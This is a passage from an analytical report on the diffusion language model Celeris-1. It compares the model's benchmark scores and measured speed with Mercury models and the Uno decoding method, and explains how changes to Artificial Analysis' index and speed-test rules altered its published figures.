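| Test | What it asks | Celeris's figure | Attributed to Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 93.7 | – |
| DROP | Counting, comparing or adding facts from a paragraph | 81.4 | – |
| IFEval | Following instructions that software can check, such as a word limit | 80.8 | – |
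| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options | 75.9 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 difficult science questions, with four options | – | 63 |
| AA-LCR | Questions about sets of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens | – | 38 |
| SciCode | Writing Python programs for scientific problems | – | 22 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions, mostly without options | – | 7 |
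| GDP.pdf | Answering from long professional documents and meeting every criterion | – | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completing 66 computing tasks by typing commands | – | 0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carrying out office work across several simulated business apps | – | 0 |
| GDPval-AA | Producing the files that 220 real work tasks call for | – | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects that last several weeks | – | 152 (rating) |

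MMLU-Pro is the only test in both columns. The outside score is two points higher, so Celeris doesn't seem to have exaggerated its own. But the 78% is the hardest of these figures to confirm, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists MMLU-Pro as retired from active reporting.

The GPQA Diamond score is less impressive than it looks because each question has four options. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5% on average.

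With reasoning switched on, DiffusionGemma scored close to Celeris-1 on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, but ten points higher on GPQA Diamond and almost 17 points higher on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Celeris-1's weakness at following instructions matters because it is meant to work inside other programs, which often need replies in an exact form.

The zeros mean different things. On Terminal-Bench, a task counts as solved only if the result passes every check, so a nearly correct solution scores zero. AutomationBench gives partial credit for each objective completed, but none if the model breaks one of the task's rules. A score near zero on AutomationBench means Celeris-1 completed almost no objectives without breaking a rule.

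GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase use judges' comparisons of two models' work to produce an Elo rating, rather than measuring the share of tasks solved. Artificial Analysis converts the AA-Briefcase rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with negative results set to zero. Its *Inception* page gives the same formula for GDPval-AA, so a score of 0% on that benchmark means a rating of about 500 or lower. Celeris-1's AA-Briefcase rating of 152 is 848 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. Under the usual Elo formula, Celeris-1 would win fewer than one in a hundred comparisons with that model.

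Long tasks are much harder than short questions partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would finish a 10-step task 60% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their errors, but this is probably harder for Celeris-1 because it doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts.

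These scores weaken the case for using Celeris-1 in agents. Saving 25 seconds over ten steps helps little if the agent then fails. A fast model can still help a stronger one by doing small jobs within a long task. According to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, the programming company Augment Code uses a Mercury model to condense the history of long coding sessions. This cut the wait from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%, with no loss of quality. Celeris-1 could do similar work, as long as each request is short and another program checks the reply.

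### Why the Intelligence Index fell from 12 to 6

In early August, Artificial Analysis gave Celeris-1 an Intelligence Index of 12. By 25 October, Artificial Analysis listed it at 6. The index had changed in between. It is a weighted average:

Intelligence Index = Σ over tests (weight × score)

Artificial Analysis used version 4.1 and a minor revision of it in August, then switched to version 4.2 in September. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, one of the tests Celeris-1 does best on, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, where Celeris-1 scores close to zero. Version 4.3 followed the same month, with harder agent tests.

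The individual scores can be used to check whether these changes explain the whole fall. Artificial Analysis gives the exact weights for version 4.3, which version 4.3.2 still used in October. For version 4.1 it gives only category weights, so the table is based on the assumption that the tests within the coding and science categories were weighted equally.

| Test | Score | Weight, 4.1 | Points, 4.1 | Weight, 4.3.2 | Points, 4.3.2 |
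|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 63 | 8% | 5.0 | – | – |
| SciCode | 22 | 12% | 2.6 | 10% | 2.2 |
| AA-LCR | 38 | 6% | 2.3 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7 | 8% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 1 | – | – | 10% | 0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience and CritPt | – | 20% | 1.1 | 25% | 1.4 |
| Agent tests | about 0 | 46% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Total | | | 11.6 | | 6.3 |

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises invented answers, and CritPt consists of physics research problems. Opper gives the October index as 6.3, and subtracting the other tests' contributions leaves 1.4 points for these two tests together. Their weights were a fifth lower under version 4.1, so they would have contributed 1.1 points.

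The August total comes to 11.6, which rounds to the published 12. An unchanged Celeris-1 could therefore have produced both results. GPQA Diamond alone accounts for about five of the points it lost. The match is approximate because Artificial Analysis also changed some graders, corrected some answer keys, and used different agent tests in August. Celeris may have updated the model during those months, but the fall in the index is not evidence that it did.

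The calculation also supports Opper's copy of the scores. The known results add up to 4.9 points in October, leaving a plausible 1.4 for the two missing tests. The calculation can't confirm the MMLU-Pro score because neither version included that test.

Celeris-1 has no score under version 5 of the index, which was released in October. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis had no results for the model on at least three of the nine tests: FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to real open-source software; Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets research tasks; and a revised CritPt. Together these make up 40% of the index, so the site couldn't calculate a total, and it still listed none on 29 November. A high score is unlikely. If Celeris-1 scored zero on those three tests and about as before on the others, its index would be around 2.

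### Mercury 2.5 and Mercury 3

Celeris-1's low scores could come from diffusion, the lack of reasoning, or a small network. Inception's models help separate these explanations because they also use diffusion but can reason before they answer.

Inception released Mercury 2.5 on 8 September. The company says it is, to its knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained, and reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second. It also claims a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2, and puts Mercury 2.5 level with GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

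Outside tests don't show a gain of that size. On 29 September, Artificial Analysis gave Mercury 2.5 an index score of 12 and Mercury 2 a score of 14. By 25 October, it had lowered Mercury 2 to 11 and left Mercury 2.5 at 12. A 40% gain on 11 would be about 15. Inception may have used tests on which its model improved more, since it says it focused training on customers' feedback and failures. Mercury 2's score fell three points in a month with only small changes to the index, which suggests that a difference of one or two points means little.

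Mercury 2.5's six-point lead over Celeris-1 is more informative. It scored twice as high on the same version of the index. Mercury 2 was also well ahead at the end of August, with 77% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 63% and 7% for Celeris-1. Reasoning probably accounts for part of this lead, since it also raised DiffusionGemma's score on the AIME maths test. But reasoning also delays the response. Mercury 2.5 took more than three seconds to begin its answer, while Celeris-1 took about half a second.

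Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. Inception says the model has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1 but runs at about the same speed, 1,068 tokens per second. A model that large would normally be far slower. Inception's figure counts total parameters, not active ones, so the most likely explanation is a mixture-of-experts design. More chips or more tokens per pass could also have helped.

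Inception says Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, says it also beats GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu. All of these results are Inception's own, and Constantin reported the day after the release that no outside group had published a test. In early December, Artificial Analysis still listed only Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5 for Inception, and neither had a score under version 5.

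The announcement does include one customer's test of a long task. TinyFish AI, which builds agents that use websites, tested Mercury 3 on 50 navigation tasks on live sites, and it completed half of them. TinyFish says this was significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's larger models, completed, but the announcement doesn't give that model's score. With only 50 tasks, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The result also depends on TinyFish's own agent software. It is still much higher than Celeris-1's zeros, which came from different tasks.

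Mercury 3 has the same standard price as Celeris-1, though Inception halved Mercury 3's price for the launch. If outside tests confirm Mercury 3's scores, Celeris-1's main advantage over it will be faster replies.

### Uno: diffusion with an unchanged model

Mercury 3 is meant to show that making a diffusion model larger can make it more capable. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, instead leave an autoregressive model unchanged and use diffusion only to guess its next tokens. Their method, Uno, is a form of speculative decoding in which the same network drafts and checks the tokens.

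They first train an ordinary autoregressive model and freeze its weights, then attach a small adapter to each weight matrix. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the original weights, and the software can switch it on or off for each position in the text. The network is the original model when the adapters are off, and can turn random tokens into a draft when they are on.

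To write text, the software repeats these steps:

1. Add a few random tokens after the text written so far.
2. Run one forward pass to draft a block of B tokens. The first comes from the original weights alone, and the others from the original weights plus the adapters.
3. Run a second pass with the adapters off, which gives the original model's probabilities at every position in the draft.
4. Accept the drafted tokens in order until one fails the check, replace that token and discard the rest. If all of them pass, add one more token from the original model.

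The second pass catches mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles". The original model gives "Angeles" almost no probability after "New", so the software almost always rejects it.

The check keeps the probability of every possible text exactly what it would have been without the drafts. Let p(x) be the original model's probability for a token x, and q(x) the probability with which the drafter proposes it. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which favours tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely.

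Suppose the text so far ends in "New":

| Next word | Original model, p | Drafter, q | Accepted from the draft | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Jersey | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Orleans | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The drafter proposes "York" too often, so the software accepts it only three times out of four. Overall, the software rejects the draft 20% of the time and replaces it with "Jersey", the only word the drafter proposes too rarely. In general, accepted drafts contribute min(p, q) to each token's probability and replacements contribute max(0, p − q), which add up to p. A poor drafter therefore makes Uno slower but doesn't change the quality of its text.

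The chance of a rejection is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all tokens, which is 20% in the example. Sahoo and colleagues train the adapters mainly to reduce this sum. Training used 7 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the roughly 23 trillion used for the underlying model, and took about 60 hours on 64 H200 chips. They found that the adapters still worked after they changed the original weights with reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives this as one reason for choosing Uno, along with its low memory use and cheap training.

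### Uno's speed and scores

Each round takes two passes. If the first token that needs checking fails, the software still gets two tokens, the guaranteed first token and the replacement. If all B tokens pass, it gets B + 1. The yield is therefore between 1 and (B + 1)/2 tokens per pass.

In practice, Uno produces few tokens per pass. With a single draft, an 8-billion-parameter Uno model averaged 1.8 tokens per pass for blocks of four, 2.2 for blocks of eight and 2.3 for blocks of 16. On a lightly loaded chip, Uno can check many alternative drafts at once, which raises the average to between 2 and 4 on most tests. In the same comparison, DiffusionGemma finalised between about 6 and 29 tokens per pass.

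Sahoo and colleagues report speedups of up to three times. The model they trained from scratch ran about 2.2 times as fast as its autoregressive base when serving one request, and 1.5 times as fast when serving 64 at once. The second figure matters more for a busy service. DiffusionGemma is faster than Uno with one request but slower with large batches.

Uno also scored higher than DiffusionGemma on nearly every test they ran. It trailed on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, with 14.3% against 17.7% for DiffusionGemma and 20% for Mercury 2. These are some of the other results, in per cent:

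| Test | Uno, 8B | DiffusionGemma, 26B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.1 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.1 | 70.7 | 77 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.3 | 70.7 | – |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 19.7 | 36 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.6 | 14.7 | 27 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 68.4 | 18.7 | – |
| τ³-Banking (customer-service agent) | 25.8 | – | 9 |

As with Celeris-1, the three models are close together on short questions and further apart on long documents and agent tasks. Mercury 2's figures come from Artificial Analysis, while Sahoo and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma themselves. Their results for it are within three points of Google DeepMind's on the first three tests, so they don't seem to have handicapped it there.

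Most of Uno's lead in quality comes from the underlying autoregressive model, since the adapters can't improve that model's quality. Comparing each fast model with its own starting point is fairer. On AIME 2026, DiffusionGemma scored 19 points below Gemma 4. Uno's method would have avoided that loss, but it would also have removed most of the gain in tokens per pass.

One of the speed comparisons with Mercury 2 is doubtful. Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2 at 1,154 tokens per second with ten requests at once. Sahoo and colleagues treat that figure as Mercury 2's total output and calculate that Uno produces about 4.6 times as much on one chip. But Artificial Analysis' output speed describes a single reply. If each of the ten replies arrived at 1,154 tokens per second, Mercury 2's total was ten times higher and exceeded Uno's. Uno's total of about 5,300 tokens per second, divided among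 64 requests, is about 83 tokens per second each.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argues that checking limits speed, and that a standalone diffusion model, which has no checker, avoids this bottleneck and can work on longer blocks. Uno's measurements support this, since quadrupling its block from four tokens to 16 raised the yield by less than a third. DiffusionGemma can also run in a mode similar to Uno's, drafting by diffusion and checking from left to right, so an operator could choose between speed and quality for each job.

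Fast diffusion models therefore don't have to be weak, but the method that guarantees no loss of quality is much slower than Celeris-1. Even three times the speed limit set by an H100's memory for a model with 8 billion one-byte parameters is only about 1,260 tokens per second, well short of Celeris-1's August speed.

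## August to December 2026: the measured speed falls and the test changes

Celeris-1 was still the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' data in December 2026, but its listed speed had fallen by about two thirds since August, from 2,158 tokens per second to 743. The speed fell by about a quarter in the first half of August for unknown reasons, while the test rules stayed the same. It then halved in November, when Artificial Analysis began counting the wait before the first token.

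### The dated readings

On 4 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Celeris-1 first among more than 250 models of every kind, at 1,581 tokens per second. The table shows this measurement alongside the others.

| Date | Tokens per second | Wait for first token | Source | Rules behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | 2,158 | – | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 14 August | 1,592 | – | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
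| 9 September | 1,412 | 0.59 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 20 October | 1,533 | 0.57 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 25 October | 1,581 | 0.55 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 26 October | 1,521 | 0.56 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 30 October | 1,663 | 0.54 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 4 November | 1,581 | 0.58 s | Artificial Analysis | 2.2 |
| 29 November | 720 | 0.73 s | Artificial Analysis | 3.0 |
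| 6 December | 743 | – | LLMBase | 3.0 |

LLMBase copies its figures from Artificial Analysis every day, so the whole series comes from one tester.

Another Artificial Analysis reading, 2,086 tokens per second, is undated. It was probably taken within about two weeks of the first reading, because it is 3% below that reading and 25% above the highest one after mid-August.

Version 3.0 of the test took effect on 3 November, a day before the reading of 1,581 tokens per second, but that reading still uses the old definition of speed. Artificial Analysis gave the time for a 500-token reply as 0.90 seconds, which equals the 0.58-second wait plus the 0.32 seconds needed to write 500 tokens at 1,581 tokens per second. Under the new definition, the same reply would count as 556 tokens per second.

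### A quarter slower by mid-August

Celeris-1's measured speed had fallen 26% by 14 August and then stopped falling. The reading on 4 November was within 1% of the one on 14 August, and the readings in between rose and fell without a trend.

Some of the change in measured speed is noise. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1 APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* gave 1,521 tokens per second in its summary and 1,464 in a table further down. In September, the two figures on one page differed by 8%. The August fall is too large to dismiss as noise.

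An outside observer can't tell whether Celeris-1 ran fewer passes per second or finalised fewer tokens per pass. If it started at 20 tokens per pass, it was running about 108 passes per second. The fall in speed would then match a drop to either about 80 passes per second or fewer than 15 tokens per pass, with the other figure unchanged.

Fewer passes per second would suggest busier chips or fewer of them. The service was only weeks old, and Celeris seems to have cut its prices by almost 90% between the launch and September. Lower prices attract customers and give the company a reason to serve more of them on each chip. Fewer tokens per pass would suggest a change to the model or its settings, for example to make it write more carefully.

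Celeris-1 took 0.59 seconds to start replying on its slowest listed day and 0.54 seconds on its fastest. This is weak evidence of a busy server, which would delay the start of a reply as well as slow the writing. A model that sends its text in blocks would show the same pattern even without a busy server, because slower writing delays the first block.

Other services changed just as much under the same rules. Mercury 2 fell from 939 tokens per second on 24 July to 794 on 29 September and 455 on 25 October. Its speed halved after Inception released the model's successor, perhaps because Inception moved chips to the newer model. Mercury 2.5 rose from 728 to 1,178 in the ten days to 4 November. K2 Horizon 375B, from the family of open models whose developers chose Uno, fell from 681 tokens per second on 30 October to 123 five days later.

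A common cause, such as harder test prompts, would have moved these models' speeds in the same direction. The swings seem more likely to come from separate decisions and traffic at each company. Celeris-1's measured speed fell by a quarter, which was a small change compared with those swings.

### The rules of 3 November

Artificial Analysis changed almost every part of the speed test at once:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
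|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | First piece of the reply | Sending of the request |
| Requests behind the main figure | Prompts of 10,000 tokens | Prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and agent tasks with many turns |
| Load | Single and parallel prompts tested separately | Several requests at once in every test |
| Token count | One OpenAI tokeniser for all models | Each provider's own count |
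| Failed requests | Not counted as a speed of zero | Counted as a speed of zero |
| Published result | Median of 72 hours | Average of the past five days |
| Frequency | Every three hours | Every six hours |

The earlier start of the clock, which turns output speed into full-request speed, matters most for Celeris-1.

The new mixture of workloads affects the wait because a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 150 pages, takes longer to process than a short one. Celeris-1 can hold such a prompt in its context, so its average includes these longer waits. Each workload counts equally, and Artificial Analysis leaves out any that a model can't attempt, which favours models with small contexts. On 23 November, Cohere's Tiny Aya Global had the shortest wait on the *LLM Leaderboard*, at 0.19 seconds, but its context of about 8,000 tokens is too small for the two longer prompts. Celeris-1 came third,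 at 0.69 seconds.

In the agent tasks, the model calls tools and receives their results over several turns. Artificial Analysis divides all the tokens the model writes in a session by the time the endpoint spends answering, excluding the time the tools take. Each turn adds another wait to the endpoint's time, and a turn that only calls a tool may add few tokens.

An endpoint can shorten those waits by storing its results for the earlier turns, and Celeris seems to have changed how it charges for this at about the same time. Artificial Analysis' combined price for Celeris-1 was $0.25 per million tokens on 27 October. It was $0.12 on 9 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Celeris-1*. The combined price assumes seven parts stored input, two parts new input and one part output:

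combined price = 0.7 × stored input + 0.2 × new input + 0.1 × output

New input still cost $0.20 and output $0.70, which together contribute $0.11. The price of stored input must therefore have dropped from about the full price of $0.20 to one or two cents.

Testing under load could slow a diffusion model more than an autoregressive one, because diffusion depends on arithmetic capacity that other requests also need. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many requests it sends at once. It also no longer publishes decode speed, so outsiders can't tell how much Celeris-1 slows down under this load. Celeris-1's wait rose only from 0.58 seconds to about 0.7, even with the longest prompts included.

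Using each provider's own token count again makes models with shorter tokens appear faster, as in Celeris's July comparison. The new count does include reasoning tokens that a provider hides from customers, which a tokeniser applied to the visible text would miss. Whether the change raises or lowers Celeris-1's figure depends on the model's tokeniser, which Celeris hasn't described.

Failures have had little effect on the measured speed so far. Artificial Analysis counts server errors, timeouts and requests refused because a customer has sent too many, but not problems with its own account. Celeris-1 had no failures in the five days to 17 November. By 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed a failure rate of 1.9%. If every failure lowered the average in proportion, that rate would reduce Celeris-1's measured speed by about 14 tokens per second.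 The actual reduction is probably smaller, because Artificial Analysis takes the median within each run before it averages the runs.

The change from a median to an average matters more for an unsteady service, because its slow runs now lower its measured speed. This effect may already have appeared in Celeris-1's wait, which was 1.70 seconds on 9 November, more than twice its later value. The median for comparable models was about the same that day as at the end of the month. Either Celeris's service was slow for several days or a few very slow runs raised the average.

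### From decode speed to full-request speed

For a single reply, the conversion is:

full-request speed = output tokens ÷ (wait + output tokens ÷ decode speed)

With a wait of 0.7 seconds, close to the values Artificial Analysis has listed since mid-November, Celeris-1 would score as follows at its early November and August decode speeds:

| Length of reply | Full-request speed at 1,581 tokens/s | Full-request speed at 2,158 tokens/s |
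|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 490 | 540 |
| 1,000 tokens | 750 | 860 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1,020 | 1,230 |

The listed figures of 720 and 743 fall near the middle of the first column. Solving the formula for the reply length gives about 960 tokens in both cases, using the waits of 0.73 and 0.68 seconds that Artificial Analysis listed around those dates. An endpoint exactly as fast as on 4 November could therefore have produced the November and December figures.

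That calculation treats the test as if it consisted of one kind of request. The next table uses invented waits and lengths for four workloads, chosen so that the waits average 0.7 seconds, and keeps the decode speed at 1,581:

| Workload | Wait per reply | Tokens per reply | Full-request speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 0.2 s | 1,000 | 1,201 |
| Prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.6 s | 1,000 | 811 |
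| Prompt of 100,000 tokens | 1.6 s | 1,000 | 448 |
| Agent task, each turn | 0.4 s | 200 | 380 |
| Average | 0.7 s | | 710 |

The result is again close to the listed speed, although other plausible waits and lengths would raise or lower it by a hundred or more. The load may also have slowed Celeris-1's writing, which would be consistent with the published numbers but isn't needed to explain them.

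The new figure, full-request speed, responds much less to changes in decode speed. Celeris-1 wrote 36% faster in August than in early November, but its full-request speed for a 1,000-token reply would have been only about 15% higher. A model that wrote instantly after a 0.7-second wait would score about 1,430 tokens per second on such a reply, far below Celeris-1's August decode speed. Celeris would now gain slightly more from halving the wait (1,018 tokens per second) than from doubling the decode speed (984).

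The fastest writers lose most under the new definition. In 0.7 seconds, Celeris-1 could have written about 1,100 tokens, so the wait costs it more than the writing of a 1,000-token reply does. A model that writes 350 tokens per second could have written only 245. The changes between the last figures under the old definition and those for December bear this out:

| Model | 4 November, decode speed | 6 December, full-request speed | Change |
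|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 743 | −53% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 314 | −27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 402 | 333 | −17% |
| Beam 1.0 | 351 | 347 | −1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum effort | 235 | 254 | +8% |

Full-request speed can't exceed decode speed on the same reply, so Haiku's rise must come from something else, such as the new token count or a faster service.

### Reasoning still hides in the figure

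On 4 November, Celeris-1 decoded 1,581 tokens per second, 1.3 times Mercury 2.5's speed of 1,178. But Celeris-1 took 0.90 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, while Mercury 2.5 took 4.05 seconds, 4.5 times as long. Faster decoding accounts for only 0.11 seconds of the 3.15-second difference. The rest comes from the wait before the answer begins, which was 3.62 seconds for Mercury 2.5 because it reasons first.

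The new output speed includes the wait, but it may still be higher for the slower reply, because reasoning tokens count as output. Suppose Mercury 2.5 spent three of those 3.62 seconds reasoning at its full decode speed. It would then have written about 3,500 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens in 4.05 seconds, a full-request speed of about 1,000 tokens per second. Celeris-1 would score 556, even though its reply reached the customer more than three seconds earlier.

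The time to first answer token also matters to someone choosing a model for quick answers. Artificial Analysis listed 0.68 seconds for Celeris-1 on 2 December. By 6 December, the site listed 2.09 seconds for Mercury 2.5 and 3.66 seconds for Mercury 2.

### The ranking in December

On 6 December, Celeris-1 was first on LLMBase's list of the 100 fastest models, at 743 tokens per second. Beam 1.0, which the company Reflection released in October, was second at 347. Meta's Muse Ember followed at 336, and two of Google's Flash-Lite models were within three tokens per second of it.

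Celeris-1 was thus about twice as fast as the next model, much as it had been in August. The size of the lead has depended on which models had a figure that day:

| Date | Fastest | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Mercury 2, 939 | HyperNova 60B, 436 | 2.2 |
| 30 October | Celeris-1, 1,663 | K2 Horizon 375B, 681 | 2.4 |
| 4 November | Celeris-1, 1,581 | Mercury 2.5, 1,178 | 1.3 |
| 6 December | Celeris-1, 743 | Beam 1.0, 347 | 2.1 |

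Celeris-1's lead was largest on 30 October, when Artificial Analysis had no speed measurement for Mercury 2.5. Five days later, Artificial Analysis had one, and the lead shrank to a third of its previous size.

Celeris-1's practical advantage over Beam 1.0 is larger than the ratio of their speeds. On 4 November, Beam took 7.87 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, nearly nine times as long as Celeris-1. At its decode speed, Beam could generate about 2,500 tokens in that time, so most of what it wrote was evidently reasoning.

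No Mercury model appears on the December list, and LLMBase gives no reason. Low speed doesn't explain the absence, because Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2 at 338 tokens per second on 26 November, which would have put it third. Inception has replaced Mercury 2, but Artificial Analysis still tests it every 18 hours, and the list includes several models from 2025 and many reasoning models. The most likely remaining explanation is a gap in the data that LLMBase receives.

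Mercury 2.5 is the more serious omission, because it could be faster than Celeris-1 under the new rules. No published full-request speed for it was found. Mercury 2's November figure was 74% of its decode speed a month earlier. At the same ratio, Mercury 2.5 would be slower than Celeris-1 based on its 25 October speed (about 540 tokens per second), but faster based on its 4 November speed (about 875).

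Artificial Analysis had apparently not measured Mercury 3 by 6 December, so the only speed available is Inception's own figure of 1,068 tokens per second. Hiner (2026) reports in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that Inception had groups of Mercury 3 agents work on improving the model, which made it 16% faster. Without that gain, it would have run at about 920 tokens per second.

If Mercury 3's 1,068 tokens per second is a decode speed that excludes a 0.7-second delay before the first token, Mercury 3 would beat Celeris-1's 743 tokens per second on requests where it writes more than about 1,700 tokens, including any reasoning.

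By late November, Artificial Analysis had also replaced output speed on its main leaderboard with the time a model takes per Intelligence Index task. GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort ranked first on that measure, and Celeris-1 had no result.
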